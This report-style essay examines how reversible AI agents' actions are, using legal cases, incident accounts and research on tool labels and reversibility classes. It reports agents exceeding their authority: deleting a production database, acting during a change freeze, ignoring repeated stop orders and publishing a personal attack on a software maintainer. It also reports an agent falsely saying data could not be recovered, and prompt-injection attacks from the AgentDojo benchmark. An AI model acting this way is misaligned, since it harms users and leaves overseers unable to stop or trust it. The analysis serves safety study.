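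Even a correction that people read and mostly believe may not change what they do. Suppose a supplier earns £5 on every £100 of goods it sells. If it sells on credit and there is more than a 5% chance that the customer won't pay at all, it loses money on average. A correction could reduce the supplier's estimate of that chance from 90% to 10%, which would be a large effect in an experiment, and the supplier would still be right to demand cash. Taylor & Sons needed its suppliers to be almost certain, in the middle of a recession, that it would pay them.

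Something similar happened to United Airlines in September 2008, when a six-year-old article about its bankruptcy resurfaced and traders took it for news. The parent company's shares fell by as much as 76% before the exchange halted trading. They recovered most of the loss once the mistake was known, but ended the day about 11% down.

### Which legal effects can be removed?

Suppose Pellow has invented a lead-free glaze, and its agent describes the recipe in a blog post a week before Pellow applies for a patent. Under the European Patent Convention, an invention must be new on the day of the application, and anything already available to the public counts against it, including Pellow's own post. It generally doesn't matter whether anyone read the post, as long as someone could have. If the agent deleted the post within minutes, Pellow might be able to argue that it was never really available,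 but relying on that argument would be risky.

The European Patent Convention makes an exception if someone published the invention in evident abuse of the applicant's rights within the six months before the application. An honest mistake is unlikely to qualify. An appeal board of the European Patent Office refused to apply the exception when a foreign patent office had accidentally published an application too early.

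In the United States, an inventor has a year after disclosing an invention to apply for a patent. The blog post would therefore barely affect Pellow's American patent but could destroy the European one. An agent that checked only American law would conclude that it had 12 months to correct the mistake, even though it could no longer be corrected in Europe.

Privileged material is easier to protect after a mistake. In American litigation, an opponent normally can't use confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, but disclosing them can waive that protection. Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence preserves the protection after an accidental disclosure in a federal case if the client's side took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to fix it. Once notified, the opponent must return, set aside or destroy the documents and can't use them until the court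 has settled any dispute.

A company that let an agent send thousands of documents to its opponent without a check might struggle to show that it had taken reasonable precautions. It can reduce this risk beforehand by asking the judge for an order under Rule 502(d), which can preserve the privilege without an argument about how careful anyone was. The rule covers disclosures in federal proceedings or to federal agencies, so it doesn't protect a lawyer's letter that an agent posts on a public website. An opposing lawyer who has read a damaging memo will also still know what it says after every copy is destroyed.

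A party can also lose the chance to recover a disclosure through inattention. In 2022, lawyers for the broadcaster Alex Jones accidentally sent a copy of his phone's contents to the lawyer for parents who were suing him in Texas. The parents' lawyer told them about the mistake. Texas's own rule gave Jones's lawyers ten days to identify what was privileged, but they didn't do so properly. The parents' lawyer then used messages from the phone to cross-examine Jones in front of the jury.

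A company may have to pay when someone has relied on its statement. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that he could buy ordinary tickets and claim the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page explaining that the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused his claim.

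In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also didn't expect customers to check one part of the site against another.

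The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It decided the case as negligent misrepresentation and didn't hold that the chatbot had made a contract, but the result for Moffatt was much the same. The case shows why a later correction has limited legal effect. Air Canada had told Moffatt that it would update the chatbot, which could protect the airline against claims from later customers, but he had already bought his tickets.

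### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free and widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make Matplotlib faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires human involvement in new code and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people operate agents from their own computers.

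The agent looked through Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It then linked to the post from the page where he had rejected the code. It summarised all this in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), which listed "Made it a permanent public record" among its completed actions. According to the same post, the agent had deleted one of its comments, but only because the link to the attack didn't work.

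The agent later apologised in the discussion and on its blog, as Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, but it left the original attack online. The apology was therefore compensation at most, and anyone who followed an old link could read the attack without seeing the apology.

Shambaugh then published his own account, which people read more than 150,000 times within days, according to Slashdot's *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code*. About a quarter of the comments he saw still took the agent's side, though this figure is his own impression and he was not a neutral observer. He noticed that these comments generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, which suggests that many people who read the attack hadn't read his reply.

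On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute that included quotations Shambaugh had never said or written. One of them warned that inaccurate content could become part of a persistent public record. Two days later, Ars Technica admitted in an *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. The site removed the article and later dismissed the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, but an archived copy of the article survived.

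Shambaugh found that the retraction had also led people to doubt the whole story, when only the quotations were false. He asked Ars Technica to restore the full article and explain exactly what was wrong with it. He also asked GitHub, which hosted the agent's code and blog, not to delete the agent's account. Deletion would have removed the attack along with the evidence of what the agent had done.

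It is still unclear whether a person directed the attack. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and apologised to Shambaugh if it had harmed him. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it only to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

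The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, and described the agent as a "scientific programming God", but it contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. The agent's GitHub activity supports the first explanation. It worked for 59 hours with no long break, published the attack eight hours in, and produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. But the operator could have sent it instructions at any time during those hours. No outsider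 has seen the private messages, and the published personality file could be incomplete or invented.

Shambaugh thinks the answer matters little to the people such attacks harm. But it does affect whether an approval point would have helped. If the operator is telling the truth, requiring a person to read each post before publication would have given that person the chance to stop this one. If the operator wanted the attack, that person would have approved it.

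## What harm follows when an agent is wrong about what can be undone?

An agent that wrongly treats an action as reversible may take it without asking. The opposite error may lead it to ask for approvals nobody needs or, after a mistake, to advise its owner to give up on data that someone could still recover. Owners and their suppliers misjudge reversibility too, and people made both errors in one weekend when an agent deleted a company's database in April 2026.

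### A backup on the same volume as the data

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the AI programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

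The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. Railway's system required no confirmation, and a single request erased the volume that held the live database in nine seconds.

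When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it made much the same mistake as the employee in *Williams v Williams*, who gave a valid command in the wrong case. But the answer is weak evidence. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* points out that an agent can afterwards produce a fluent explanation unrelated to what caused the action, and recommends relying on session logs instead. ServiceNow has a commercial interest here, since it sells software for controlling agents, but its point is correct.

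Crane himself was wrong about the backups. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, as its documentation stated, so the request that deleted the volume also deleted its backups. His newest usable backup was three months old.

By Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild three months of reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had disappeared from the database, but Stripe, the payment company, kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

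The deletion could be undone. Railway also kept off-site copies in case of fire or hardware failure. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane on Sunday, the company restored the data within 30 minutes. Both men confirmed this to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway says the customer got everything back, and Tom's Hardware (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full". Railway has an interest in making that claim, but Crane had attacked the company in public and contacted lawyers the day before, so his agreement gives it some support.

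The recovery didn't undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. It also created a new problem, because the firms had spent the weekend entering bookings by hand. Simply restoring Friday's database would have erased those entries, as rollbacks erased later work in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments.

A careful reader of Railway's website could easily have expected this deletion to be reversible. Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, advertised a 48-hour grace period. That period applied to volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard. But an agent typically sends its requests through the API, the interface for other programs, and there the deletion took effect immediately. A rule that let an agent delete volumes because "Railway deletions can be undone for 48 hours" would have relied on a protection that Crane had in the dashboard but his agent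 lacked. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a week later that the API now allows 48 hours as well.

### A rollback that was supposed to be impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from the programming platform Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

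When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, the agent answered that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced, he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The agent could have found the right answer in Replit's quick-start guide. Under the guide, as quoted in The Stack, a rollback discards "any database changes" made since the last checkpoint.

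Every account reports that the data was recovered, but they differ on who recovered it. Fortune credits Lemkin, while a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish-language blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. They may differ only in whether they credit the person who clicked the button or the company that built it.

Lemkin was lucky that he didn't believe the agent. He told Fortune that in future he would challenge such an answer. Someone who believed it would have stopped looking, perhaps until the recovery window had closed. Pellow's agent could cause the same harm if, after mistakenly applying to strike the company off the register, it told the directors that the application was final. They might spend two months moving contracts to a new company when they could have withdrawn the application.

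People who think data is gone also start repairs they don't need. The clearest example is Crane's Saturday of rebuilding bookings, though he had good reason to start because Railway couldn't promise him anything better. Repairs can also do damage. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes matters worse. An agent that believes the old database is unrecoverable might build an empty one in its place, and a later rollback would have to deal with both databases.

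An agent that is too pessimistic before it acts does less dramatic harm, but it uses up its owner's attention. Suppose Pellow's agent edits 200 product listings a week, all with saved earlier versions, and writes two public announcements. If it classes everything as irreversible, Pellow's owner receives 202 requests for approval, and only two of them matter. She would probably become less careful over time, as some of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey did, and more likely to approve a bad announcement without reading it.

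### Stop messages that the agent ignored

Some owners let an agent take risks because they expect, perhaps wrongly, to be able to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails anyway.

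The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described Yue's messages to the agent on his blog. At 6.00 pm she asked what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6.01, to stop at 6.02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6.03. The agent kept running commands, one of which carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it hadn't stopped until she killed all the processes on that computer.

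Yue thought the agent had ignored her first instruction because of compaction, in which the software summarises earlier parts of a conversation to make room. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she believed the summary had left out her instruction. This is plausible, but the agent's own account doesn't fit it very well. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). As with PocketOS, the apology isn't good evidence of what happened inside the agent. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored four messages that had just arrived.

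It is unclear how many emails Summer Yue lost. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) puts the number at more than 200, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists the event as a reported attempt to delete them. At least one of the agent's commands moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may well have been able to restore them.

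A stop message works only if the model reads and obeys it, and this agent had already disregarded an instruction. Killing the process worked because it didn't depend on the model obeying. But that took Yue several minutes, and Crane would have had nine seconds to do the same.

### The agent that gave away 52 million tokens

Also in February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger about $300 in cryptocurrency and sent roughly $441,000. Its builder, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who writes online as pashpashpash, explained the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

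Pash had given the agent a wallet holding $50,000 and an account on X. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in its name and sent it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and giving them to people who begged from it. Then a technical fault made its conversation unusable, and Pash had to start a new one. He told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages.

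The agent relearned the habit of giving tokens away but not that it already owned 52 million of them. When a man asked for money to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent everything.

The mistaken belief here was about a balance, and nothing suggests that anyone expected the transfer to be reversible. The miscount was expensive because the tokens moved on Solana, a public blockchain, so only the recipient could return them. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he sold them all within about 15 minutes. He received only about $40,000, probably because there weren't enough buyers for so many tokens at once.

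That makes the size of the loss hard to state. The tokens were worth $441,000 at the market price, but Pash couldn't have sold them for that either. The publicity also brought in trading fees, and by the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000, so some traders suspected a stunt. The blockchain confirms the transfer and the sale, but the explanation depends on Pash, who gained from the attention. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026), an early report, put the value at about $250,000 and said the agent had mistakenly sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens. Pash's version is more detailed and explains why the agent sent its exact balance, so it is probably more accurate.

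### Paying twice after a restart

Lobstar Wilde restarted without information about what it owned. A restart can also leave an agent without information about what it has already done, so it may repeat a payment. This could explain why Pellow paid its £4,800 glaze invoice twice.

Suppose the software that runs Pellow's agent saves a copy of the agent's memory, called a checkpoint, at 9.00, before the agent starts on the day's invoices. At 9.01 the agent pays the glaze supplier, and at 9.02 the program crashes. The software restores the 9.00 checkpoint, in which the invoice is unpaid, so at 9.03 the agent pays it again. The restoration works as designed, but it resets only the agent's memory and doesn't reverse the first payment.

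Programmers usually guard against this by giving each payment request a unique reference. If the same reference arrives twice, the payment service treats the second request as a repeat and doesn't pay again. This works well for an ordinary program that resends the identical request. But a language model that starts again from 9.00 writes a new request, and if it also makes up a new reference, the payment service treats the request as a separate payment and pays the supplier again.

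An approval point may not help either. Suppose Pellow's owner had approved one payment of £4,800 at 8.55. The checkpoint would contain her approval but no record that the agent had used it, so the agent could use it again after the restart. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, concludes that a system that restores its own records without tracking outside effects will re-send payments or bring back revoked permissions. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offered any way to roll back.

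Marking the invoice as paid before sending the money doesn't solve the problem, because a crash between the two steps leaves the supplier unpaid and the invoice marked as paid. A better method is to save the payment request, with its reference, somewhere that the restoration won't overwrite. After a crash, the software can check with the bank whether that payment went through, and resend the identical request if it didn't. The software should also store the owner's approval there and mark it as used once the agent has used it.

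Agent software often leaves it to whoever builds the agent to ensure that each tool call takes effect exactly once. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents, and found that none enforced this.

Deliberately restoring an earlier state can mislead people in the same way. If the agent orders ten times too much clay and Pellow's owner rewinds the conversation to before the order, the order disappears from her screen, but the clay still arrives on Thursday.

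### What incident reports leave out

Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and Railway's chief executive intervened. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had made the same kind of mistake, but it drew much less attention. In *Postgress volume lost*, a user called antjanlaban describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleting the wrong one through the API. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. A bot later marked the request as solved because nobody had added to it.

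Railway has since said that it keeps disaster backups even for customers who don't set up their own, so it might have been able to recover antjanlaban's data too. The thread doesn't show whether anyone tried. A person would think Railway could recover a deleted volume in half an hour if they knew only about PocketOS, or not at all if they knew only about antjanlaban.

Early reports can also stay in circulation after they prove wrong. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin had no way to roll back the changes, then quoted Replit's chief executive on the company's backups a few lines later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant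 data loss" among the consequences, although Railway recovered the data. Its entry on Lobstar Wilde, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), attributes the transfer to a misunderstood request, whereas Pash says the cause was a forgotten balance. A researcher who counted irreversible losses from such summaries would get the wrong total. Some reports also disappear. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly mentions a user whose files Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted, and adds that the user's post about it is gone.

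Even accurate reports wouldn't show how often agents make these mistakes, because nobody knows how many similar actions went well. Experiments give a rate, but only for artificial conditions. SmarterArticles summarises an October 2026 benchmark by Zhiping Zhang and colleagues, who gave agents 286 tasks and recorded 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of runs, the agents did something their users hadn't authorised. The researchers chose situations known to make unauthorised actions more likely, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. They also measured whether agents exceeded their authority, not whether the agents knew which actions could be undone.

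In their results, agents overstepped slightly more often when no obvious harm followed (20.8%) than when it did (17.9%). This matters for incident reports because, outside a laboratory, a harmless overstep would rarely make the news. Someone who restores a folder from Git a minute after their agent deletes it has little reason to tell anyone.

Some industries collect reports of near misses. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, receives more than 100,000 a year, according to KPMG, a consultancy that worked on its reporting system. Similar records for agents would show how often an undo command works when someone needs it. Public incident reports can't show this because they rarely include successful recoveries, which makes agents' mistakes look harder to reverse than they are. But these reports also omit mistakes that nobody has noticed, such as a duplicate payment to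 a supplier who keeps quiet, and those become harder to reverse over time.

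## What do the labels on an agent's tools say about undoing their effects?

Jer Crane didn't know what his access token could delete until his agent had used it. A label on the delete command might have warned the agent in time. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, supports roughly this kind of label. Under MCP, a program called a server offers the tools, and a program called a client runs the agent and passes on its tool calls.

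### MCP's hints

Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard's own blog, describes four yes-or-no labels, which it calls hints:

- **Read-only:** the tool changes nothing.
- **Destructive:** the tool may delete or overwrite something, and doesn't only add to what is there.
- **Idempotent:** repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside people or systems.

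The server's developer supplies the hints and may leave them out. If they are missing, the client should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy something, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

None of the four hints is about whether anyone could undo the action. The destructive hint comes closest, but Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, contrasts destructive changes with "additive" ones. A payment adds an entry to a ledger, a filing adds a document to a register, and an announcement adds a post to a page. A developer could therefore honestly mark the tools behind all three of Pellow's mistakes as non-destructive. A tool that moves emails to the trash for 30 days is arguably more destructive by this definition, but its effects are much easier to undo.

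The hints can't describe refund terms either. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel and finds that the flight is non-refundable. The flight and hotel tools could carry identical hints, because a yes-or-no value can't specify a cancellation fee, a deadline or whose agreement is needed.

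Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways an agent's outside actions can go wrong, and what a tool would have to disclose or allow to prevent each. The idempotent hint partly covers one of them, accidental repetition. No hint shows whether a compensating step exists, whether an earlier call took effect, or whether the tool can hold an action before it becomes final. The hints don't cover authority to restore either. A developer can put such details in a tool's written description or in a custom field, but other companies' clients won't recognise a custom field.

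Many developers don't supply even the four hints. In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers. About three quarters of the tools had at least one hint, but a single publisher had produced 45% of all the tools and filled in every hint on each one. Among the other publishers' tools, 47% had no hints. Only 3.1% of all the tools were labeled destructive.

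The hints can also be false, since a dishonest server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The standard requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source clients and developer toolkits and found that a destructive hint changed nothing by default in 39 of them.

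### Four classes and a ratio

Researchers have proposed labels that directly address undoing. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. It uses exec(*a*) for the effect of action *a* on the world, and ∘ for doing one thing after another.

- **Idempotent (I).** The action doesn't change the world. Formally, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*). Reading a file is an example.
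- **Reversible (R).** There is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, where id means no change. Creating a file is reversible because the agent can delete it.
- **Compensable (K).** No exact inverse exists, but a further action, comp(*a*), leaves the world in a state that the user's new instructions accept. Cancelling a ticket for a fee is an example.
- **Irreversible (X).** No compensation exists, or it would cost too much.

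The formula for the first class doesn't match its description. It requires only that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file. This matters little because the rest of the argument relies on the description. The last class is a bigger problem because Zhai and colleagues give a settled financial transaction as an example of it, which would make Pellow's second £4,800 payment irreversible even though the supplier returned it within the week.

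They then define a reversibility ratio for a task *T*:

ρ(*T*) = (number of available tools in class I or R) ÷ (number of available tools)

Suppose Pellow's agent has eight tools for the company's accounts. Five only read data, such as invoices and bank balances. One edits product listings and saves the old version, one places orders that suppliers will cancel for a fee, and one sends instant payments. Six of the eight are in class I or R, so the ratio is 0.75.

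The ratio counts tools without measuring how often the agent uses them. If all 40 of the agent's calls on Monday are reads and half of its 40 calls on Tuesday are payments, the ratio is 0.75 on both days. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless infer that a run of *n* calls should include at least (1 − ρ)*n* with an unavoidable cost, which would be ten of the 40 calls here, but Monday had none. The inference needs a further assumption, for instance that the agent uses all its tools equally often. Pellow could also raise the ratio to 0.875 by installing eight more read-only tools, without making its payments any easier to recover.

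The paper's main result concerns a user who changes her instructions after the agent has started. If an earlier action conflicts with the new instructions, an I action needs nothing to undo it, and an R action needs only its inverse. A K action needs compensation, and no planning can avoid that once the agent has acted. If the conflicting action is an X action, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions.

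This follows from the definitions, as noted in the proof, which takes only about a sentence for each class. If an irreversible action is defined as one that nothing can make up for, then a cleverer planner can't make up for it. The result is still a fair warning against expecting better models to solve the problem afterwards. But it doesn't help decide whether a particular payment belongs in class K or class X, which Pellow would need to know before paying. Planning can also help before the payment, if the agent delays it until the user has seen the rest of the work.

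The classes are useful when correct. Zhai and colleagues tested a method that finds the earliest K or X action in conflict with the new instructions, undoes the work from there and keeps everything before it. Over 144 runs, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, against 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again. It discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. The tools were simulations that the researchers had already sorted into classes, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone can sort real tools correctly.

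Zhai and colleagues conclude that the only way to lower these costs is to change the tools, for example by adding ways to compensate. Researchers have built few such systems. *Always-On Agents* found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. These works cover three different abilities: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. The survey describes the last as even rarer. Its count covers research publications, so it is weak evidence about commercial products. Railway, for example, added an undo period to its API about a week after the PocketOS deletion.

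### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi published a more detailed scheme, Reversibility Classes, in November 2026. It has five classes, with suggested permissions that range from letting the agent act alone at R0 to never letting it act alone at R4.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example from Pellow |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Reading an invoice |
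| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state, authority to put it back, and no outside observer | Editing a private draft after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step to an acceptable equivalent, at a limited and knowable cost | Ordering clay that the seller will take back for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access and availability | Removing an employee's access to the bank account |
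| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Emailing a secret glaze recipe to a competitor |

A tool starts in the class of its broadest possible effect, and rules can lower the class for particular inputs. For example, a database tool that can delete records might drop to R0 for a simple query. Waghmare and Sufi warn that such a rule has to match a form known to be safe. A command that begins with SELECT, which usually reads data, can still call a function that changes something. A tool the system doesn't recognise gets R4.

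A draft registry, compiled with help from AI, covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It puts 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4.

They then worked out which class a client would assign to each tool if it had only MCP's hints. Read-only tools became R0 and other open-world tools became R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and the rest R1. No combination of hints leads to R2, because no hint concerns compensation.

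The two methods disagreed on 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared, or about a quarter. The hints gave a higher class than the registry for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. For 41 tools, a client using the hints would ask for approval when the registry's rating did not call for it. For another 20, the client would not ask when the registry's rating did call for approval. Developers had marked ten of those 20 tools read-only, but the registry rated them irreversible. These figures measure only disagreement, and either set of labels could be wrong about a given tool.

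### Why half the ratings matched

Sufi, who wrote the scheme with Waghmare, reviewed 150 of the registry's tools. He declined to rate two for lack of evidence and gave 75 of the other 148 the same class as the registry. This 51% agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody independent supplied correct answers to score either set of ratings against. For 139 of his ratings, Sufi approved an AI system's proposals in batches, and some of those proposals were mistaken. One put a browser search tool in R0 and overlooked an option that makes it write a file.

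The choice of tools also lowered the figure. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, and these accounted for much of the disagreement, although they make up only 9% of the registry. If each class were weighted by its share of the registry, the match would be about 74%.

Agreement varied widely by class. Sufi kept 28 of the 34 tools that the registry had put in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4, but only one of the 31 in R1, the class for restorable changes. He moved 15 of the R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The disagreements arose partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. The disagreement over R1 matters because it is the class in which a designer would most like to let an agent make changes alone.

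### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

To see what the classes would do in practice, Waghmare and Sufi used 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, from two public benchmarks. τ²-bench consists of customer-service tasks, and AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. The researchers counted the recorded calls for which different rules would have required approval, without running the agents again.

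They compared a simple rule that requires confirmation before any change with their own session guard, which applies the classes and records what the agent has read. Once the agent has read data, the guard classifies any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The planted attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link the success to a particular action. The guard would have required approval before all 29 actions, and the simple rule before 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

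The guard covered 11 more attack actions than the simple rule, with nine more requests. All 11 depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can hide data in the address it opens. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard covered 18 actions, the same as the simple rule. The gain therefore came almost entirely from tracking where information might go, rather than from finer judgements about what someone could undo. In the banking tasks, both rules covered all six attack actions. In the banking, airline, retail and telecoms tasks without attacks, both led to the same number of requests.

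This is disappointing for anyone hoping that reversibility labels would spare users some approval requests, but it is unsurprising because the guard asks about every action labelled R2 or higher, which includes most changes that affect other people. The replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the 29 attack actions when asked.

Waghmare and Sufi also simulated saving a copy of a private file before the agent added to it, which can lower the action to R1. Of 59 such additions, 15 qualified for R1. Skipping approval for those 15 would have removed one approval request from the ordinary runs and 14 from the runs with planted instructions, where a user might well have wanted to be asked.

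### When restoring the old version is the mistake

A tool's reversibility class is only as reliable as the recovery method behind it. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy erased a second person's later work. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had edited the file since the agent did. It never erased anyone's work, but it left the agent's mistake in place whenever someone had made a later edit.

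The documented way to undo a commit in Git removes the latest one, whoever made it. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake there. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work wasn't lost, but someone would have had to notice that it was missing from the project's history.

The researchers tried a similarly cautious method in the database, changing a value back only if it was still the value the agent had written. This repaired the agent's error when someone had edited a different row, but did nothing when someone had edited the same row.

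Some recoveries also left small traces. When a table that numbers its rows automatically was created and then deleted, an empty table that the database uses for counting remained. The registry puts creating a table in R2 because deleting the table doesn't restore the earlier state exactly.

The browser experiments show most clearly why a tool shouldn't have one fixed label. The researchers typed text into a web form, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. They tested Safari by a different method, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. Unsaved text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three browsers, but if the page had been saving every keystroke on the computer, all three restored the text. The registry has a single label for "close tab", R3, even though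 the text was recoverable in only some of these cases.

### Are only 0.8% of tool calls irreversible?

The quality of the labels would matter less if agents almost never did anything irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example. Anthropic drew 998,481 calls at random from its public API, which other companies use to access its models, and had Claude classify each one from the surrounding conversation.

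Claude looked at each call without seeing the whole task, so it could miss the significance of a harmless-looking step that has a serious effect later, as when the OBR's developer uploaded a file before its release. It also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the calls directly, although they checked the method against internal data. A conversation would rarely show whether a recipient was solvent or which rules governed a payment, so 0.8% is best read as the share of calls that looked irreversible to a model with limited information.

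The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many small calls. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent might read and edit files hundreds of times in one task. If such an agent checked twice as many files before sending the same email, the share of its calls that are irreversible would roughly halve, though the email would be just as hard to recall.

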